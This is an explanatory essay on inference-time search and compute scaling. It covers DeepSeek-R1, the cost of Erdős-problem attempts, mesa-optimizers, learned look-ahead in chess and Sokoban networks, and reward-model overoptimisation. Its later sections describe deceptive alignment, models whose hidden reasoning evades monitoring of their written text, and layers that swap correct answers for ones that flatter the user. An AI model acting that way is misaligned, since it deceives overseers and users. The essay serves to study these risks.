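k = M + 3(M − 1)D/G

For M = 14, the compute budget allows the small model about 258 attempts per question if G is 0.16 times D, about 63 if G is 0.79 times D, and only 16 if G is 22 times D. The more the developer expects people to use the model, the less extra compute the saving in training provides for each answer.

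The small model with extra attempts usually did better on easy and medium questions or when little use was expected, while the larger model usually did better on harder questions or when heavy use was expected. As in Go, a search can choose only among the solutions its model generates, and no search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions at any budget up to 256 attempts.

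The comparison favours the small model in two ways. The large model got no extra attempts. Also, to measure how hard each question was, the researchers sampled 2,048 answers to it, eight times the largest search budget, and did not count that computation.

Later studies also found that the best method depends on the question. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters, using a well-chosen search method, beat one with 405 billion on a standard mathematics test. The best search method varied with the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the question. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found no method that was always best. When they used the best method for each type of model, performance kept rising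 with the compute budget.

### How models learned to reason at length

OpenAI released o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it had trained a comparable model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. The program rewarded responses for reaching the correct answer, and also for separating their reasoning from the final answer.

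Training then compared the 16 answers with each other. An answer with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If four of the 16 answers are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. With a success rate of 1%, this happens 85% of the time.

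DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the first version of R1, wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, over 10,400 steps with 32 questions each. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not favour longer answers, but they grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as the model began to check its work and try other approaches. The answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further training on human preferences.

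R1 uses more computation on harder problems without being told to. On 366 competition problems from 2024, it averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% of the problems. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote among 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, even though the 16 answers together use about 11,400 tokens, more than R1's average for one answer.

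Older methods such as majority voting can still improve the scores of models that reason before answering. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over 64 answers raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of the 64 answers was correct on 90% of the 30 problems, so always picking a correct answer when there was one would have solved only one more problem than the vote.

This kind of training also needs a capable model to start from. In DeepSeek-AI's early experiments with smaller models, the answers got longer and more repetitive without getting better. Small models could, however, learn from R1's reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47%. The small models learned to write out the reasoning as well as the answer, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network learned only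 to select a move. Distillation therefore reduced the computation per token, but the small models still had to write long answers.

### Why tree search didn't work for DeepSeek

DeepSeek tried AlphaGo's method before settling on this one. It had the model divide its answers into steps, ran a Monte Carlo tree search guided by a value model, and trained both models on the results, hoping to repeat the cycle.

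DeepSeek-AI give two reasons for the failure. First, text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. Limiting how far the search could extend each branch kept it manageable, but the search tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. Second, the value model was hard to train, and because it guided every step, its weakness limited the whole loop.

The value model looks like a greater obstacle than the number of continuations, since Go also has far too many to search and a good policy rules out most of them. A single wrong sign can make a half-written proof worthless. To find out whether a partial proof can succeed, the model has to finish it, probably several times, and each completion takes hundreds or thousands of network evaluations. Process reward models had similar problems in DeepSeek's experiments. Steps were hard to define and hard to check, and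 the language model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

DeepSeek noted that tree search does improve answers when a good value model already exists. Eight months later, *DeepSearch* (2025) put tree search back into reinforcement learning. It avoids having to define a step by cutting the text every 256 tokens, so a solution of 16,384 tokens is at most 64 pieces deep. Longer pieces left too few branches for the search to find correct solutions.

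For AlphaGo, DeepMind's programmers wrote the rule that picks the next line to explore and fixed how the results combine, and the network cannot change either. For R1, DeepSeek specified only the reward, and the model learned during training to check its work, backtrack and stop, all while writing a single text. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, ran 1,600 simulations for every move of self-play, even when there was only one sensible move.

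A long enough AlphaGo search eventually tries every legal move. R1's learned form of search has no such guarantee, because R1 has only the text it has written so far, and it sometimes continues with a wrong idea through to its final answer.

A model can also learn from a hand-written search. Yu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on complete records of their tree search, including abandoned branches. The model then explored websites and backtracked on its own. It reached 87% of the search's performance with 2.7 times less compute at inference.

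### The price of an Erdős problem

By 2026, AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics, but their developers rarely said how much computation the failed attempts had used. On 1 August, OpenAI presented solutions to ten problems, at a cost of about $2,000. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a fair price would include any failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a benchmark to supply the missing figures. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean within $300 and 72 hours.

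Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the others solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
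|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 14 successful attempts together cost less than $5,400, so more than 97% of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 on problems Astra never solved. When failed attempts are included, each solved problem cost about $10,000 in the benchmark run and $44,000 over all attempts.

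Every successful attempt on the three additional problems cost more than $300, which was over the benchmark run's limit, so repeating that run many times might still not have solved them. It remains uncertain whether Astra could solve the problems it failed. If it had a one-in-five chance of solving a problem on each try, it would still fail all three tries about half the time.

Lean makes the checking reliable but adds to the cost. When OpenAI disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May, the written proof was 18 pages long and its Lean translation was 1.2 million lines. A model may have found a correct argument but used up its budget before it finished formalising it.

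According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. AI could clearly solve more than the five problems Astra had solved, but without knowing OpenAI's computing budgets, outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from more computation.

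First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research problems with known but unpublished solutions, shows what extra computation adds to the same model. In October, Astra alone solved seven of ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much.

### Is progress getting more expensive?

If models improve mainly by using more computation per task, progress could slow once tasks become too expensive. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference on every task. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning has pushed AI toward using more computation per task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and replies to it.

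Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so developers benefit only if they also pay to generate those outputs. He also thinks reinforcement learning uses computation inefficiently. His evidence comes from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much computation for inference raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the second gain as half the first and concludes that matching a hundredfold increase in inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Without the rounding, the figure is about 4,300.

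In Hex, a tenfold increase in training computation replaced a fifteenfold increase in search. Ord estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in inference takes a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning. That would be a much worse rate, although the estimate leaves out the rest of a model's training.

Epoch AI agrees that more inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task that a model can already sometimes solve. But it distrusts the factor of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axes, the chart has few points, and better training methods can make the slope much steeper.

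Their main reply is that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed five million. Each token cost more, so the total price fell only threefold over those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that prices generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

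Benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on tests than in practice. The fall might also slow once models become too small to have general abilities. Even if the fall is fast, Ord's claim about the newest abilities could still hold, because those can be expensive every year while last year's become cheap, which leaves the best-funded users with a lead.

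The cost per task can also rise either because models are doing larger tasks or because they need more compute for tasks of the same size. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that larger tasks take more work for people too. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and a model does a one-hour job for $5. If next year's model does a ten-hour job for $50, the cost per task has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human cost. If it instead needs $50 for the one-hour job, the cost has risen to 50% of the human cost, and another tenfold increase would make the model more expensive than the person.

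Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost. It makes an exception for results such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much more computation relative to human cost. Its graphs illustrate this distinction with invented data, so they aren't evidence of which kind of progress occurred.

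One reader suggested checking whether inference costs grow faster than the length of the tasks models can complete. The answer may differ between fields. Where results are easy to check, Redwood Research expects that a model can often keep trading computation for longer tasks at a poor but useful rate, for example eight times the computation for a task twice as long. At that rate, a task ten times as long takes a thousand times the computation, and its cost relative to a person's rises a hundredfold.

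## When does training produce a network that searches internally?

DeepSeek's R1 learned to try several approaches within one text, although its developers never wrote a search procedure for it. A network might also learn to search inside a single evaluation, without writing out the alternatives. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because its search runs one level below the training process that produced it.

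"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A system can get good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search. A network that plays a strong chess move may have compared several lines of play, or it may only have matched a familiar pattern. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which it did.

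### Optimising in training or at run time

Hubinger and colleagues suppose that performing a task reliably takes some minimum amount of optimisation. Training can do this optimisation in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the trained network can do it by working out a response to each case as it comes up. They expect training to do most of the optimisation, and to produce finely tuned rules of thumb, or heuristics, when developers use vastly more computation to train a model than to run it. By that reasoning, AlphaGo Zero's network should consist of heuristics, because training it took about a billion times as much computation as choosing one move.

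Hubinger and colleagues treated Go, chess and shogi as exceptions because the best programs for these games had a hand-written tree search around the network, so much of the optimisation happened at decision time. They attribute this to the variety of positions in these games. As Jones later argued for Hex, a search only has to deal with the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position a player might meet. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network able to play chess well without an added search would have to learn something like a tree search itself. Researchers can now test this guess because several such networks exist.

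Training may also produce a network that searches because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a very short description of a complicated policy. For example, a general procedure for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn on the way through one large maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce the general procedure even if it only ever uses one maze.

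### Why the internal objective would matter

If a network searches, its actions depend on the objective it searches with, and no programmer writes that objective. Training selects whatever internal objective gave good results on the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent gets the same reward there whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that searches for red things will still use its planning skill, but to reach a red object instead of a door.

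"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the problem of matching the internal objective to the training objective inner alignment. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers want. Solving it wouldn't help with an agent that was rewarded for reaching doors but learned to look for red things, because the reward was already correct. The paper's greatest concern is deceptive alignment, in which a capable model with a different objective behaves during training as if it were aligned. According to the paper, the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

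A hand-written search is easier to supervise than one that a network learns to run internally. AlphaGo's programmers can list the moves that its hand-written search tried, read the value it gave each one, and reduce the number of simulations. They can do none of this with any search inside the network unless someone finds it first.

### A toy model of the choice

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* contains a small model of when internal search pays. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options, so picking the best of 32 options takes 5 bits. Training supplies P bits in total. The environment contains N situations, each of which needs its own policy. The learned model supplies x bits at run time, and training must first spend f(x) bits to produce a model that can do this. The rest of the training goes into tuning,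 spread evenly over the situations. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total largest. Training can't spend more than it has, so P − f(x) must not be negative.

Suppose that P is 10,000 and that f(x) is x², a function made up for this example. The total is greatest where its slope, 1 − 2x/N, is zero, at x = N/2. With ten situations, the best x is 5. Learning to search then uses 25 of the 10,000 bits, and tuning gives each situation 997.5 bits, or 99.5% of the total.

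With 1,000 situations, the formula gives x = 500, which would require 250,000 bits. Training has only 10,000 bits, so x can be at most 100, which leaves no bits for tuning. Each situation still receives 100 bits, ten times what tuning alone would give it.

| Situations (N) | Limit on x | Best x | Bits from tuning | Total bits per situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
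| 1,000 | No search allowed | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 9.975 | 14.975 |

The last row caps run-time optimisation at 5 bits because a network has limited computation for each decision. The total falls from 100 bits to 15, and tuning supplies two thirds of that. The cap can easily be this low. A search that tests candidates one by one needs 2ˣ tests to supply x bits, so 1,600 tests supply less than 11 bits, and 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ tests. Better search methods supply more bits per test, but the available computation limits them too.

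Training supplies 2,000 times as many bits as the network does in one situation, yet search still provides a third of the total, even under the cap. A large ratio of training to running therefore does not rule out internal search. Training's contribution has to be large after it is divided by N, and nobody knows N for a real task. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, but the same patterns recur in many of them, so the number of situations that need separate policies must be far smaller. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call the definition of N vague.

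The shape of f(x) also matters. If f(x) is x², the first few bits of search require very little from training. But if no search works until training has used 6,000 bits to build its parts, then under the cap of 5, each situation would receive about 9 bits with search and 10 without, so training would produce pure heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar concern that gradient descent, the standard training method, may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place, because it improves a network in small steps.

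### Does a fixed budget leave room for search?

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov disputed the simplicity argument. Programmers like short programs because they save programmers' time, and with unlimited computation the shortest program is usually a search. His extreme example is bogosort, a very short but hopelessly slow program that shuffles a list until it happens to be in order.

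Vendrov describes gradient descent, by contrast, as tuning a computation with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. This budget is fixed, so a network that uses part of it to generate and compare candidates has less left for a better direct policy. Vendrov therefore expects training to settle on a diffuse bundle of heuristics. His figures come to about 10¹⁰ FLOP for one evaluation, close to the 1.6 × 10¹⁰ estimated earlier for AlphaGo Zero's smaller network.

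One commenter answered that training still favours short descriptions, because simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible parameters and gradient descent is therefore more likely to find them. Vendrov replied that gradient descent tends to find small parameter values, which isn't the same as finding a short program. He allowed for exceptions such as randomised mazes, where there may be no shortcuts for heuristics to exploit, so search is relatively efficient.

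John Wentworth, whose version of the simplicity argument Vendrov had quoted, replied that search doesn't have to be wasteful, because some heuristics are general. To guide a search for a route, a program can ignore some of the obstacles, solve the easier problem, and use that answer to judge which directions look promising. The same method works for a very wide range of problems. Search is also recursive, since planning a journey includes planning how to reach the station, and a network could use the same mechanism for both. If so, a little general-purpose search could replace many separate heuristics and be worth the computation it uses, even when the total available is fixed.

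Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed partly about what "search" means. For Vendrov, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. He considers people "not very search-like" because they solve hard problems through abstraction and analogy and evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities. Wentworth counts any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good plan, so trying candidates one after another is only the crudest kind of search. Vendrov objected that this definition would include methods such as Gaussian elimination, which calculates the solution to a set of equations without trying alternatives.

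For alignment, the broader meaning seems more relevant. The agent that plans routes to red objects is dangerous because it can pursue the wrong goal in mazes it has never seen, whether it compares a thousand routes or derives one directly. But the argument about computation concerns the narrower meaning, so a network that evaluates few candidates isn't a counterexample to that argument.

Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether AlphaZero's policy network searches internally. Vendrov expected, without much confidence, that it doesn't, although it learns to imitate the results of a search. Another participant was sure that it does search.

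### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a closely related network, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the tree search and studied single evaluations. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it stores at each square.

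The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that each had one winning move and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network plays the knight move because of the checkmate that follows, the activations on h4 should affect its choice even though the rook hasn't moved there yet.

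To test this, the researchers altered one detail of the position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that changed Leela's output a lot but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position, a technique called activation patching. If the winning move becomes much less likely, the square held information the network needed.

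Replacing the activations on the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability) by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons, the largest effect among all the other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

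Leela passes information between squares through 360 components called attention heads. They found that one head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the number that controls this link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. Other heads link squares that a particular type of piece can move between. Stopping the heads that match the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its new square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

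Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a very simple model, to predict the third move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters was right 15% of the time, so the probe wasn't working out the moves by itself.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult tactical positions. It isn't evidence of search in the narrow sense, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several lines. They also selected hard puzzles that the network had solved. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first move went to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the others.

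Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked directly for evidence that a network compares alternative lines of play. He selected 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of around one half. Disturbing the activations on the third-move square of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines by their consequences.

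Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and fainter traces of the seventh, which seems close to the limit. The head in layer 12 responds to the same pattern of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, which looks like a general mechanism. But the head's role depends heavily on the pattern and on whether checkmate is near, and other heads take over in other cases, which looks more like a set of tricks for specific situations. Cruz concludes that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

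### When other parts of the network overrule the look-ahead

Even where the look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a way to read off which move Leela would choose after each layer. Leela's rating rises from 351 at the input to 2,268 after the last layer. In many puzzles, however, an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first, but the final output is a losing or weaker move. After similar filtering for difficulty, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

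The earlier tests gave much the same results on the forgotten puzzles as on solved ones. The third move's square mattered, the head in layer 12 carried the information back, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. The failure arose in the last layers, which favour safe play, while 87% of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

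Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the correct move, so the training objective didn't cause the mistakes. The network had apparently learned a habit that is sensible in ordinary games and applied it to positions where it doesn't work.

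Look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on the move that Leela's network outputs, so the network is neither a pure optimizer nor a bundle of heuristics. If an inspection for mesa-optimization finds a search procedure inside a network, that doesn't prove that the search controls what the network does. Even when a network gives a wrong answer, it may have computed the right one internally.

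### Planning in Sokoban

Leela learned from the output of a tree search, so its look-ahead might just imitate that search. Networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, provide a test without that complication. Planning helps in Sokoban because a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) retrained a network that DeepMind researchers had designed in 2019. The network has only 1.29 million parameters and learned by trial and error from rewards, without a search algorithm or a supplied model of the game.

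The network is recurrent, so it keeps some of its internal state from one step to the next. It applies three layers three times before each action. Extra steps therefore give it more serial computation. When the researchers showed it the first position six more times before it could move, its success rate rose by 4.7%. It benefited most on levels with long solutions. On levels it solved only with the extra time, the network without it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

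A probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance, and changing the activations the probe reads changed what the network did. The plans became longer and more accurate during the extra steps. Most of the benefit from extra steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. On medium levels, the benefit then slowly declined, perhaps because the network had learned better heuristics for when to think.

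The network also learned to gain extra time. At the start of a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its score by 0.1 points. Finishing a level earned 10 points, so six extra steps are worth taking if they raise the chance of finishing by about six percentage points. The plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments outside them. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When retrained with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, the network replaced many of the circling steps with waiting.

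In 2024 the team thought, with low confidence, that the network was not searching. They counted a process as search only if it generated several plans, evaluated them and selected the best, and they couldn't find a value for each plan in the network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism and reached a different conclusion.

For each direction, the network has sets of activations laid out like the board. A high activation on a square means a box there will move in that direction. The network builds paths forwards from each box and backwards from each target, extending both a few squares at a time. If a path runs into a wall, a negative value appears there and spreads back along the path, erasing it and letting another form. When two paths lead away from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the one with the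 stronger activation is left. Removing the connections that cause this suppression left both paths active.

The network depends heavily on the board-like activations. It has 96 sets of activations, called channels, and 59 of them hold paths. Erasing the stored contents of those 59 reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the success rate by 41.3%. They found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

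Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. It generates partial plans, discards bad ones and selects among the rest, so it searches even in the narrow sense, though only among a few candidates. It is less clear whether it has an objective "explicitly represented within the system", as the 2019 definition requires. The strength of a path's activations serves as a rough measure of its value, but doesn't include the penalty for each step. The network normally takes the shorter of two paths only because the shorter one connects box and target first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer path. Training rewarded short solutions, so the network's preference for whichever path connects first is a real example of an internal criterion that departs from the training objective, though the difference is harmless in Sokoban.

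Sokoban is also a favourable case for internal search. The 900,000 training levels are all different, so heuristics for particular levels help little, and the recurrent design gives the network more time to compute. Hubinger and colleagues had listed both conditions as favouring mesa-optimizers, and Vendrov's exception for randomised mazes also applies to Sokoban. The result shows that gradient descent can reach a search procedure, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens in networks trained on text.

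### Does a built-in search reduce the pressure?

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a hand-written search might make mesa-optimizers less likely, because a network gains less from doing its own optimising if a tree search already does it. In the toy model, external search would add bits of optimisation in every situation without taking any away from training.

Leela fits this claim poorly, because its network learned to look ahead even though it belongs to a program with a hand-written search. This is probably because the network was trained to predict the search's visit counts, which depend on what happens several moves later. Any internal look-ahead that helps predict those counts reduces the training error, even if the finished program would find the same move by searching. Using a tree search to produce training targets can therefore increase the pressure for internal search.

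A design in which the network never learns from the search's output might behave as Hubinger and colleagues hoped, but the network would still have to evaluate positions, and predicting who will win a sharp position also takes some look-ahead. A fair test would train the same network with and without a search around it and compare the look-ahead inside the two versions. None of the experiments on Leela or Sokoban did this. They show only that internal planning can develop in both settings.

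The external search makes the internal one less important to the final move. Given enough simulations, the full Leela program solves the forgotten puzzles, because the external search finds the winning move even if the network's last layers rank another move higher. Programmers can inspect the external search, which is an advantage even if the network also looks ahead.

### What changes when a model reasons in text

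A network can do many calculations in parallel, but within one evaluation it can perform only as many dependent steps as it has layers, because a calculation that needs an earlier result must happen in a later layer. Leela has 15 layers, and information about the third move reaches the first move's square around layer 12. That leaves few layers for a longer chain of dependent steps, which may be why its look-ahead fades by the seventh move.

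Giving the network more steps doesn't remove every limit. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their Sokoban network to larger boards and tested it on simple but very long zigzag corridors. It solved them up to a size of 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however many extra steps it was given. In the later work, making the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong helped longer paths persist and let the network solve a 40 × 40 level. The limit there had been the stability of its plan rather than the number of steps.

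Writing text lets a language model carry out more serial steps than a single evaluation allows. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next evaluation, so a result from the last layer can return to the first. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out a chain of up to a million dependent layer computations instead of 100. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that the ability to store and recall intermediate results would favour mesa-optimizers, and written reasoning provides that ability.

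It also weakens Vendrov's objection. His argument depends on a fixed budget, but a model that decides how long to write can use more computation on a hard problem without giving up any of its heuristics. In the toy model with 1,000 situations, this raises the cap on x. If a model tests candidates one by one, about 1,000 times as much computation adds 10 bits, raising the cap from 5 to 15. The total then increases from 15 bits to almost 25, and the share from run-time search grows from a third to about 60%. The way R1 learned to reason is consistent with this.

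This helps anyone who worries about hidden objectives, because people can read which options the model lists, how it compares them and sometimes what it is trying to achieve. In an ordinary transformer, information from one token's later layers can reach the next token's earlier layers only through the text, so any chain of reasoning much longer than the number of layers has to pass through what the model writes.

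However, they can read only part of the search. The evaluation that produces each token may include its own look-ahead, as Leela's does. The model may also use words in a different sense from the one a reader assumes. Sandmann and colleagues cite work on language models in which intermediate layers contain the correct answer and later layers replace it, for example with one that agrees with the user. A reader would see only the replacement in the text. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

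High inference costs push in the same direction, because they give developers a reason to train models to reach the same answers in fewer tokens. Such training moves work out of the text and into the network's internal computation, which is hard to study. Researchers have taken years to describe a few layers of look-ahead in a chess network.

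## What goes wrong when search relies on an imperfect learned evaluation?

A search returns the candidate that its evaluation rates highest. A learned evaluation overrates some candidates and underrates others, and the highest-rated candidate is usually both good and overrated. The search therefore selects for overrating as well as quality, which is why Christiano doubted that tree search would preserve alignment.

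A search that evaluates more candidates is more likely to include one that the learned evaluation scores badly wrong. Suppose a value network greatly overrates one candidate in 10,000. Such candidates hardly affect the average error that training reduces, so training may never correct their scores. A search over ten candidates will include one about once in a thousand searches, while a search over 100,000 will almost always include at least one.

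### How much of the winning score is real?

Suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same distribution. The score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest score among 100 candidates averages about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of that score on average. The selected candidate's true quality therefore averages about 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the evaluator were perfect.

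| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | With a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In this example, more search always helps, but the overestimate grows as fast as the quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when errors are normally distributed, the share of the score that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, that share is 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth. The best of 100 then scores 7.9, of which 0.8 is real quality.

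Improving the evaluator can help more than extending the search. Averaging two evaluators with independent errors halves the error variance, which raises the real share to two thirds and the true quality of the highest-scoring of 100 candidates to 2.05. With a single evaluator, the search would need more than 300 candidates to reach the same quality.

The result is very different if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one candidate in 100 has an error above 1, one in 1,000 an error above 10, and one in 10,000 an error above 100. Among ten candidates, large errors are rare and the winner depends mostly on quality. Among 10,000, the largest error is probably above 100, while the best true quality is typically below 4, so the search picks the candidate with the largest error. If errors are independent of quality, that candidate is on average almost no better than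 a random one, even though its score is higher than the winning score in a smaller search.

### How strongly does best-of-n select?

The usual measure of selection is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the selected answers depart from what the model would normally write. It is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each one. For best-of-n it equals

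log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. Selection makes the very best answer the model can write n times as likely, which gives log n. The second term accounts for winners that fall short of that best answer.

For n = 16, the measure is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83. For n = 1,000, it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so sampling about 60 times as many answers makes selection only about three times as strong. In the example with normal errors, the winner's true quality grows almost in proportion to the square root of this measure.

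### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues tested selection with reward models, which companies train to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then use to train a language model or select its answers. Asking people to judge thousands of selected answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold scores. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with this model, reserved a tenth for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest. They then used a proxy to select answers and checked the gold scores of those answers.

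The gold score rose at first and then fell as selection became stronger, a pattern known as overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain from best-of-n followed

R = d(α − βd)

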